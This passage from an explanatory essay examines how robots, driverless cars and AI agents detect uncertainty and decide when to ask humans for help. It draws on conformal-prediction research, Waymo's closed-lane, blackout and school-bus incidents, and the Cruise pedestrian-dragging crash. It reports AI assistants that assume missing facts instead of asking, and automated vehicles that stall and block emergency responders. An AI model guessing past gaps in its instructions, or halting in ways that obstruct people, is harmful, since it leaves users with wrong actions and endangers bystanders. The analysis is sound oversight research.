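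Suppose the engineer instead starts each of five models with its own random guess for the weight on handwriting, and fitting doesn't change the guess because none of the comparisons involve handwriting. With guesses of −1.3, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.3, all five models still predict 85% for flyers, but their predictions for the notes range from 61% to 96%. That spread would prompt the system to ask the person. This works only because the engineer listed handwriting as a feature, since an ensemble can't show uncertainty about a feature that all its models leave out.

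Language models make this harder, because runs of one model share the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) tested an ensemble in which a single language model chose a robot's next step 20 times, with different worked examples in its instructions each time. Each option's probability was the share of runs that chose it. This method did well at some settings, but in some cases none of the 20 runs chose the right option, so its probability was zero. The method also took 20 times as much computing as a single run.

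### Distance from past cases

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues requests help when the nearest stored case is too far away, but they assume in their proof that it already has the right measure of distance. A real detector has to construct that measure. A simple detector checks whether each feature of the scene falls within its range in the record. None of the twelve pictures contained handwriting, so the new pile, which does, fails the check and the robot asks a person.

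The trouble is how much else fails it. Say the detector triggers when any feature falls outside the range that held 99% of its past values. With two independent features, a perfectly ordinary scene triggers it 2% of the time. With 100 features, an ordinary scene triggers it 63% of the time. The engineer could widen each range to cover 99.99% of past values, which brings false alarms back to about 1%, but then a feature has to be much stranger before the robot asks about it. (Twelve pictures are also far too few to find either range.)

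Distance says nothing about age, either, so a new pile of flyers looks familiar even if the owner has begun to collect them.

### What a language model says about its own confidence

An agent built on a language model can state how sure it is, which takes little computation and no access to the model's internals. Lin and colleagues tested this method in August 2026 in three experiments with four models, using records of real agent runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

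Part of the problem is that calibration at each step doesn't show how often a whole run will be free of errors. An agent that states 90% confidence at each of ten steps and is right at 90% of them is perfectly calibrated step by step. If its errors are independent, only 35% of its runs will be error-free. If they all fall in the same few runs, 90% will be. The step-by-step calibration is the same in both cases, and Lin and colleagues found that errors in real runs are linked.

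They therefore measure calibration separately at several checkpoints along a run. Consider a hypothetical agent that always states 70% confidence but is right 80% of the time early in its runs and 60% of the time late in them. If equal numbers of early and late statements are pooled, the agent is right 70% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated. In the real data, pooling hid similar overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

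Lin and colleagues also point out that a model cannot use introspection to estimate the uncertainty that comes from unreliable tools and changing surroundings. Likewise, it cannot tell this way whether its owner has changed their mind since the record ended.

### Setting the threshold with known cases

*Conformal prediction* tests a model on cases with known answers and chooses a confidence threshold that would have worked on them, so the model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate. Ren and colleagues, at Princeton and Google DeepMind, applied the method to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are both on the counter.

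The engineers first calibrate the system:

1. They collect 400 cases of the kind the robot will meet, and label each with the right next step.
2. For each case, the language model writes four possible steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is right, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score. (Scoring whole sentences works badly, because the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length.)
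3. For each case, they compute a mismatch, which is 1 minus the score of the right option. It is large when the model thought little of the right answer.
4. They choose a tolerable failure rate ε, say 15%, and sort the mismatches from smallest to largest. With N cases, they take the one in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, and call it q. Here that is the 341st.

In a new case, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q. If only one option is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

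Suppose q is 0.8, so an option needs a score of at least 0.2 to stay in the set. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both stay and the robot asks which to use. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.08, only the plastic bowl stays, and the robot heats it without asking.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument that doesn't depend on how good the model is. If the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its mismatch is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions in the ranking. So the chance that it is no larger than the 341st is at least 341/401, just over 85%, and in those cases the right option is in the set.

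An unlucky draw of 400 cases can still give a poor threshold. Ren and colleagues allow for this by calibrating more strictly, so that the success rate reaches the target for 99% of possible draws. To keep the failure rate at or below 15%, they calibrate as if the limit were about 11%.

For a job with several steps, the method uses the lowest score that the correct option receives at any step. The set includes the correct option at every step exactly when that score clears the threshold, so one threshold covers the whole job.

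### How KnowNo did

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls under vague instructions such as "a few blocks", with 200 trials for each method and type of vagueness. KnowNo stayed closest overall to its target success rate of 85%. Simple Set, the main comparison, uses the same scores without calibration, adding options in order until their total passes a chosen level. Asking the model whether it was "certain" or "uncertain" worked well at some success rates, but did not let the user choose the rate.

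Two tests used real robots. One sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked healthy food, and the robot knew only some of that person's preferences. The other handled objects in an office kitchen. The researchers tuned Simple Set to produce correct plans as often as KnowNo did:

| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
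| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The kitchen robot could meet the target and still complete only 76% of its tasks because the target applies to plans, and some of its correct plans failed in execution.

Asking clearly helps here, but in the sorting test KnowNo asked the person at least one question in 92% of trials, with a target of only 75%. A weaker model requires even more questions. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the kitchen tasks, without running the robot, the system still planned correctly 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases. The guarantee holds even with a bad model because the person helps more often. It also assumes that the person answers correctly.

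Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to teams of robots. Treating the team as one robot soon becomes unworkable, because five robots with ten possible actions each have 100,000 joint actions. In their planner, S-ATLAS, the robots choose in turn, each considering the earlier choices, so five robots compare ten options each. Every robot has its own set of acceptable options, so a supervisor can see which robot needs help. If a robot's set contains more than one option, the team tries choosing in a different order, and asks a person only after a fixed number of attempts. In their experiments, S-ATLAS asked for help less often than KnowNo applied to the whole team, and the difference grew with the size of the team.

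### What the guarantee leaves out

KnowNo's set shows whether the model's scores are spread over several options, but not whether the case is familiar. If the desk robot gives "recycle" a score of 0.85 and "leave it" 0.10, the set has one member and the robot recycles the notes, even if the case is unfamiliar.

The guarantee still holds, because it covers the average over all cases. Suppose 5% of the robot's cases involve something it has never learned about, and it gets every one of them wrong. It can still reach 85% overall if it succeeds in about 89.5% of the others. Those 5% matter most to anyone worried about rare and permanent errors. Engineers could calibrate separately for unfamiliar cases, but they would first need a way to detect those cases, which they still lack.

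Calibration also needs more answers than an owner is likely to give. Labelling 400 cases took Ren and colleagues about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. With twelve cases, the highest success rate the counting argument can guarantee is 12/13, or 92%. At the desk, the robot can't get even that guarantee, because it has already used its twelve comparisons to fit the model and has none left to check it with.

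### When the calibration cases get old

The counting argument fails if the new case doesn't come from the same source as the old ones. Preference drift causes a failure of this kind that the robot can't detect.

Suppose KnowNo meets its 85% target in the owner's house, and over the next eight months she reverses her wishes in a fifth of all cases. If her new choice is never in the robot's set in those cases, success falls to 0.8 × 85% = 68%. The desks, the instructions and the model haven't changed, so the scores and sets haven't either, and the robot asks exactly as often as before. Failing to ask more often as success falls is a serious failure in a detector, and the strong rule's demand for extra caution with old data looks sensible by comparison.

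The obvious repair is to recalibrate. The robot can use only its most recent labelled cases, or give older ones less weight. *Adaptive conformal inference* goes further and corrects the threshold after every case. Let α be the failure rate that the robot currently calibrates for, and ε the rate it wants. After each case,

new α = α + γ × (ε − error)

where the error is 1 if the right option was missing from the set and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the correction. With ε = 0.15 and γ = 0.02, each failure lowers α by 0.017, which makes the sets larger and the questions more frequent. Each success raises it by 0.003. The two movements balance when 15% of cases fail.

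This works even if the owner's preferences change in unknown ways at unknown times. If failures become common, α falls until the set contains every option, including the right one. Adding up the corrections shows that, starting from α = 0.15, the average failure rate after 1,000 cases is within about 4.4 percentage points of 15%, whatever order the changes come in. Because this is an average, the robot can still fail often for a while just after a change.

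The robot also needs to learn the right answer after every case, and in most cases a household robot doesn't. The owner's reply shows whether the right option was in the set, but the robot gets a reply only when it asks. If it acts without asking, the owner may be silent only because she hasn't yet missed her notes. A robot that counted her silence as success would keep raising α and so ask less and less.

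A robot could check its calibration by asking its owner about a random share of the cases in which it would otherwise have acted. If it made 20 such decisions a day and asked about 5% of them, it would ask one extra question a day. Collecting 400 answers would take 400 days, so the oldest would be 13 months old, older than the eight-month-old record that raised the problem. Collecting 60 answers would take only two months, but a success rate of 85% measured on 60 cases has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, against 1.8 for 400. A robot with one owner therefore has to choose between a recent estimate and a precise one, while a company with thousands of machines can have both if what it learns from one customer applies to the next.

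### Waymo and the closed lanes

Driverless taxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, handle ordinary traffic well, but in 2026 they repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Like a model of human preferences, the cars needed to recognise an unusual situation, although the question was where they were allowed to drive rather than what someone preferred.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a company filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The recall notice, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), describes a software update, starting on 16 June, meant to detect such zones and avoid entering them. Freeway rides resumed in July. *Waymo Issues Two Important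 Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, and a car on Interstate 280 that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles while they were holding back traffic. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says the ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can deal safely with construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in other states, and on 19 November it filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole driverless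 fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the US road safety regulator's record of the first construction-zone recall, describes a car that "may enter and drive at speed" in such a zone. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the November recall concerns a car that enters a closed lane and keeps driving in it. On Interstate 280, officers had to block a Waymo car with their cruisers, and the Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The car may have contacted Waymo's own staff, but none of these accounts mentions a request for help.

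The regulator's record doesn't establish whether the cars could tell they were in an unfamiliar situation. NHTSA says that in the first set of incidents the car may have wrongly put avoiding other freeway dangers first, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If its priorities were wrong, the car may have recognised the zone and still ranked something else above it, in which case a better detector wouldn't have helped. An earlier Waymo recall involved a failure after detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which, on faster roads, the car may slow down but not stop after it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

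The second November recall involved a car that stopped following an officer's instruction too soon. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a crash on 8 May at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. The officer's signal was recent and still in force. A rule that distrusts information because of its age would have made this error more likely, since the safe course was to keep obeying the last clear order until a new one came. Waymo says it finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

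The incident counts don't show how good the detector is. Eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days would be a miss rate of 1.1% if the fleet had encountered 1,000 closures, and 0.011% if it had encountered 100,000. A useful report would give the number of closures the cars encountered, how many they recognised, and how uncertain the software was when each car entered a closed lane. If the uncertainty was high, Waymo needs a better response to it, but if it was low, the detector failed and no rule for when to ask a person would have helped.

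For now, Waymo deals with closed lanes by keeping its cars off freeways. This works whether or not a car can recognise a closure, just as a list of protected actions works whether or not a household robot can tell that its data are thin.

### A fair test of a detector

Researchers could test whether a detector can find gaps in a preference model's data by creating a gap on purpose. They would collect practical choices from a few hundred people, remove every choice that involves one kind of object, such as anything handwritten, and fit a preference model to the rest. Someone other than the detector's designers should choose what to remove, because designers tend to build in the features they expect to matter.

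Each detector would then receive a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases and select 10% of them to ask a person about. Its score would be the share of the preference model's errors in that 10%. Picking cases at random would catch about a tenth of the errors, so a detector has to do much better than that to justify the interruptions. The number of questions has to be fixed, because a robot that asks about everything catches every error.

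The researchers should test many unfamiliar cases and report them separately. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one error in 20, they would need at least 59 errors on unfamiliar objects, all of them caught. They should return to the same people eight months later, collect new answers, and run the same detectors without recalibrating them. If the detectors still caught most of the errors, asking in unfamiliar cases would be a workable policy even with an old record. If they caught only the errors on new kinds of object, the robot would need a time limit as well. If they did no better than chance on objects their designers hadn't thought of, the robot would not have asked about the handwritten notes, and only a safeguard outside the model could have saved them.

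## Whether a person will answer in time and answer well

If the robot notices the handwriting and asks about it, the owner's reply helps only if it is right and comes before the robot has to act. The learning proofs assume a mentor who answers at once, and KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the answer is correct. Some of the best evidence on how people respond in practice comes from driverless taxis, whose software regularly sends questions to paid staff.

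### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars were correctly programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also asked a remote human assistant to confirm that they were making the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to the congestion.

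In a later filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the worst of the outage. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of the service the next day. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, and one car can stop several times.

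The small share of bad cases caused serious problems. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals, an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, and cars in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. The telephone line for emergency services was also backed up. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

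Waymo's main remedy was to have the cars request confirmation less often. It had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began sending the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the company could alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, and the cars then didn't need to contact an assistant about dark traffic lights. In effect, Waymo now answers the question once for the whole fleet. That should work well for power cuts, but the next problem that affects many cars at once may be one for which nobody has prepared a message.

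Critics wanted more than a software update. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, disputed that the outage was a freak event, saying "California loses power all the time." In the same article, the engineer Philip Koopman proposed mock disaster drills with city officials present. Cyprus Mail reports that Koopman also wants regulators to demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake, and that Cummings wants federal rules on remote staff, including backup for catastrophic failures. Both experts would require companies to get extra permits once their fleets pass a certain size. A union of rideshare drivers asked for rules that would allow a company's permit to be suspended after dangerous incidents.

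Waymo was slow to release facts that would help in judging these demands. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company declined to tell the regulator in public how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. At a city hearing on 2 March, it still wouldn't give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published worldwide figures two weeks earlier. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of assistants on duty at any time at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. Those figures describe February, so the ratio on the night of the blackout may have been different.

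### Why questions arrive together

One assistant for 43 cars may be enough. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that an exchange typically lasts seconds and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone replies. The cars may request help even when they could confidently proceed. These requests do little harm on a normal day because an assistant is free to answer them.

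An invented example shows how this can fail. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask a question once every 100 minutes on average, and each answer takes an assistant one minute. Together the cars send about 30 questions a minute, and 70 assistants can answer up to 70. If the questions are independent of one another, more than 70 will arrive in the same minute less than once in 10,000 years.

Then the power fails in a city with 1,000 of the cars, and each starts to ask a question every 10 minutes. Ignoring the other cities, that makes 100 questions a minute. The assistants still answer 70 a minute, so at first the number of waiting cars grows by about 30 a minute. The growth slows because a waiting car doesn't reach another dark traffic light, but the number levels off only when about 300 cars are standing still, each for more than four minutes at a time.

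The staffing was fine for independent questions. It failed because a single cause made every car uncertain at once.

To keep up with 100 questions a minute, the company would need 30 more assistants, or answers that take 42 seconds instead of a minute, or 30% fewer questions. The extra staff would have little to do on an ordinary day. The real situation is harder than the example in at least two ways. According to Waymo's letter, a request can go only to an agent certified for that type of request, so fewer than 70 people may be able to answer a given question. Smith, a legal scholar, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Smith also suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can create spiralling delays, worse than the staff shortage alone would produce.

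Household robots would mostly avoid this queue, since each one asks its own owner. But one event can raise many questions for one person. If the owner moves house, nearly everything becomes unfamiliar to the robot in the same week, and the strong rule makes it ask about all of it when she has little time to answer.

### Several agents and one person

A person who runs several software agents at once faces a smaller version of Waymo's problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites an internal Anthropic study in which employees built tools to sort their agents' competing requests. The paper itself presents a mathematical model of when each agent should ask.

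In the running example, every agent is buying something for the same manager and lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can search old records for the requirement or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the manager a question. She is available in a given period with probability a, and then answers at most one question. While a question is waiting, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The aim is to minimise a total that adds w for each period of delay, c for each search, κ for each notification and η for each answer.

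The requirement is in the records with probability p, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = p α (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p (1 − α)^k)

This falls with every failure, because failures suggest that the requirement isn't there.

For an agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds. The first is the number of failed searches after which it should ask. The second is the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for the reply. With a question pending and the manager away, another search is worthwhile as long as

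q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

The bracketed term is what a successful search saves, which is the manager's time and an average wait of 1/a periods. If w = η = 1, a = 0.5, c = 0.1, p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the waiting agent gives up searching after five failures. With the same values, an agent that has not yet asked should ask at once if κ, the burden of a notification, is 1.5 or less, after three failures if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60. So when a notification is only a small burden, the agent should ask first and search while it waits.

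The least intuitive result concerns agents that do have other work. One might expect them to be in less of a hurry to ask, but they may need to ask sooner. Let w = κ = η = 1, c = 0.1 and a = 0.5, let the requirement be in the records with probability one half, and let a single search settle whether it is there. The expected totals are:

| Agent's situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
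| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent with nothing else to do should search first. The busy agent should ask first, because it can do its other work while the manager answers but not while it searches. This is the better policy even though the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. With these settings, being busy changes the better policy from searching first to asking first whenever p is between 0.42 and 0.525. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's attention.

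They also prove that no priority score based on one task alone can always pick the right question to answer first. In their example, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the manager should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only she can resolve, she should answer B first, because the search for A's answer will probably succeed and leave her free for the third. A rule that has each machine ask whenever its own information is old or sparse can't take the other tasks into account.

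The proposed policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and adds up these delays. Over 864 small simulated cases, its average total was within 0.07% of the best possible, and it beat three simple rules for when to ask by 18% to 31% on average. Its advantage over a policy that ignores the queue grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. In a trial with real language-model agents, it saved 11.2% compared with that policy when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive. The saving varied so much between the ten runs (a standard deviation of 27.2%) that the trial is weak evidence by itself.

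In the model, the manager's availability in one period doesn't depend on her availability in the previous period or on how many questions are waiting, and all her answers are correct. The model therefore leaves out the two problems that occurred, or could have occurred, at Waymo.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody in it was coming the other way. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car passed the bus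 while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally in all, and none hit anyone.

The car had done the right thing before it asked. If nobody had replied, it might have stayed where it was.

Driverless car companies say that their software can reject bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven of the companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. It also suggests that the agent may have had no US driving licence or may have received an outdated picture. The first seems unlikely for an agent in Michigan, since the staff without US licences work in the Philippines. A simpler explanation is that a car can reject advice only when it has its own evidence that the advice is wrong. If an assistant suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist in it, the car can wait. But this car had requested help with the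 same thing its software was uncertain about, so it had little to check the reply against.

The car could have weighed the chance that the reply was wrong against the harm a wrong reply could cause. Suppose the car is 70% sure that the bus signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active drops to about 2.3%. If passing an active school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should drive on only when that probability is below 0.1%, so one "No" isn't enough. A second "No" from another assistant would lower it to about 0.02% if the two make their mistakes independently, but they might not if they are looking at the same blurred image.

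Because people make mistakes, a robot can be justified in asking a person again, just as it can sometimes be justified in overruling its owner, as discussed earlier. Both decisions depend on knowing how often the person is wrong. Waymo says in its letter that it measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and that an agent who makes a mistake is instantly decertified until retrained, but it gives no error rate. Pressure to answer quickly could also make errors more common when many cars are waiting for answers.

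### People who seldom have to step in

A driver who takes over from an automated car has to work out what is happening and act on it, whereas an assistant at Waymo only has to answer a question. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to do this. The average was just under 3 seconds, well within the ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. Where the average was longer, the times also varied more, so a system designed around the average would not give the slowest drivers enough time. The studies usually stopped timing when the driver first steered or braked, which doesn't show that the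 driver had understood the situation.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people do badly in this role. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is likely to include the hardest situations. An operator who rarely runs the process by hand loses the skill to do so. People also can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. The more reliable the automation is, the less practice the operator gets, so operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training. Waymo's assistants don't have to keep watch, because they respond to requests instead of monitoring cars. But this means they start each case without context and have only seconds to understand it.

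Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission to take risky steps. They may have stopped reading the requests, or 93% of the requests may have been fine. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to intervening when something looked wrong. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so much of the oversight depended on the agent detecting its own uncertainty.

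This suggests that the desk robot should save its questions for cases that deserve them. An owner who has said "yes, fine" to forty piles of flyers may say the same to the next pile without looking, even if it is her notes.

### Whether people want to be asked

How much a question bothers someone depends on the person, so a machine has to learn this the same way it learns their other preferences, and it may learn it just as badly.

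Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, built a test of this for personal assistants. It covers 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as how far it may act without approval and how it should ask for missing information. Each preference has one setting for work and one for personal life, making 28 per user. The four simulated users are based on television characters, with names and places changed so that a language model can't recognise them. Each user goes through 99 sessions over four simulated months. In 94 of these, the assistant works with the user and can learn from the user's reactions, though the user never names a setting. The other five are scripted events, each changing one setting because something the assistant did turned out badly.

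The researchers tested four language models with four kinds of memory. These are the averages, in per cent:

| Assistant's memory | Right setting | Right for both work and personal life, where they differ | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Search over past messages | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
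| One running file of notes | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |
| Researchers supply the setting | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

Choosing at random would get 45.2% of the settings right, so months of experience barely helped three of the four systems. Those three look up memories that resemble the current request, and they mostly find the content of old tasks. In a sample of 334 decisions, they retrieved a relevant preference only 7 times. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. A search over past messages returned the reminder but not the objection, and the assistant again chose to contact the user unprompted.

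The file of notes worked better because the assistant read all of it every time. But it also led the assistant to apply preferences too widely. When a user wanted different things at work and at home, the assistant applied a preference from one setting to the other in 26.9% of cases. A household robot could make the same mistake in learning when to ask questions. If its owner snaps at it for asking about mugs, it might learn to ask her less about everything, including her papers.

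Preferences about how to ask for information and handle several topics were the hardest to get right, at 34% to 44%. Telling the assistant what the user wants didn't fix everything. When the right setting required it to ask for missing facts, it often asked too little and assumed the rest. The percentages may not carry over to real people, because there were only four simulated users and the researchers had to fill in some settings themselves. The tendency to guess is more likely to carry over, because it comes from the language models rather than the users.

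The strong rule leads to a regress. If the robot's record of how often its owner wants to be asked questions is old or sparse, the rule requires the robot to ask her about that too, so it has to interrupt her to find out whether it may interrupt her. Avoiding this requires fixing some rules in advance, such as which actions always need her permission.

### Testing the people as well as the machine

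Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. Outsiders can't currently judge this because all seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants step in.

A company could measure how quickly and accurately its assistants reply by mixing cases with known answers into their ordinary work. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is wrong, it would need about 3,000 such cases without an error. It should report the slowest reply times as well as the average, and repeat the test during a drill in which a whole city's cars ask at once, because results from ordinary days wouldn't show how well assistants handle that load.

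For household preferences, researchers could have robots ask their owners practical questions at random times of day, then ask the same questions again in the evening, when the owners are free to look at the object. As in the test of old answers, they should ask some questions twice that evening to allow for ordinary inconsistency.

In both settings, the researchers should also record what the machine would have done without an answer. The machine should ask if timely replies are right more often than its own choice, especially when the most is at stake. If they are on ordinary days but not during a blackout or a house move, the machine needs a plan for such disruptions that doesn't depend on a reply.

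## Whether stopping or doing nothing is safe

When nobody answers, most machines stop or leave things as they are, and the strong rule depends on this being harmless. That is nearly true at the desk, but it is harder to defend for driverless taxis, because a stopped taxi can block a road other people need and may start again for the wrong reason.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from the company Cruise and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. Koopman reconstructs what followed from the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Counting from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

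1. At −2.9 seconds, the Nissan hit her in the next lane at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi was tracking them both, and the paths it predicted for them crossed, but its software never considered that they might collide.
2. At −0.78 seconds, she entered the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at once would have avoided her. The car sent its braking command half a second later.
3. At 0, the car hit her at 18.6 mph. Its collision detector took the frontal impact for a side impact, and a front wheel ran over her.
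4. At 1.78 seconds, the car came to a stop.
5. At 1.83 seconds, it moved off again to pull over, with the woman underneath.
6. At 8.8 seconds, it stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

According to Cruise, the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because of the side-impact reading. A map error contributed, since the software didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Carrier Management (2024) reports that most of the woman's body was out of view of the lidar, the laser sensor that detects objects. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them.

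The car's software never recognized that somebody was under it. Luu writes, in notes on the investigation that Cruise commissioned, that the programming allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, which the software misidentified as a failed speed sensor. A crude check on the wheels limited the harm even though the software was still wrong about the car's surroundings.

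A fallback that moves the car needs correct information about the situation, but one that keeps the car still after any collision only needs to detect the collision, which this car did. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

Koopman advises that after a collision, a car should locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. He also thinks a brief wait for remote staff is justified. Cruise's remote staff had a live view within five seconds of the impact, so if the car had waited about three more seconds, a person could have looked before it moved. It is less certain that this person would have responded well. One remote assistant reported seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet, yet Cruise's response team first graded the accident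 as minor, based on what remote assistance had told it.

Cruise had faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic. Koopman suggests this could have led its engineers to favour getting out of the way, which might explain why the car moved so quickly.

### When standing still does the harm

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire near a bar in Austin, Texas. The Austin Chronicle reports that about eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the car was picking up a passenger nearby and got stuck sideways while attempting a U-turn. A police officer scanned a code on its side to reach Waymo's staff, then climbed in and drove it to a car park. Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes. In CBS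 News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, the company says the car had begun the U-turn to clear the way.

The ambulance took another route. Minutes later, firefighters found four or five more Waymo cars queued at a junction on the corridor they had set up for ambulances, with ambulances stuck behind them. Police and fire crews waved the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after the crews contacted remote assistance. The city's ambulance chief said that other crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the first blockage affected any patient.

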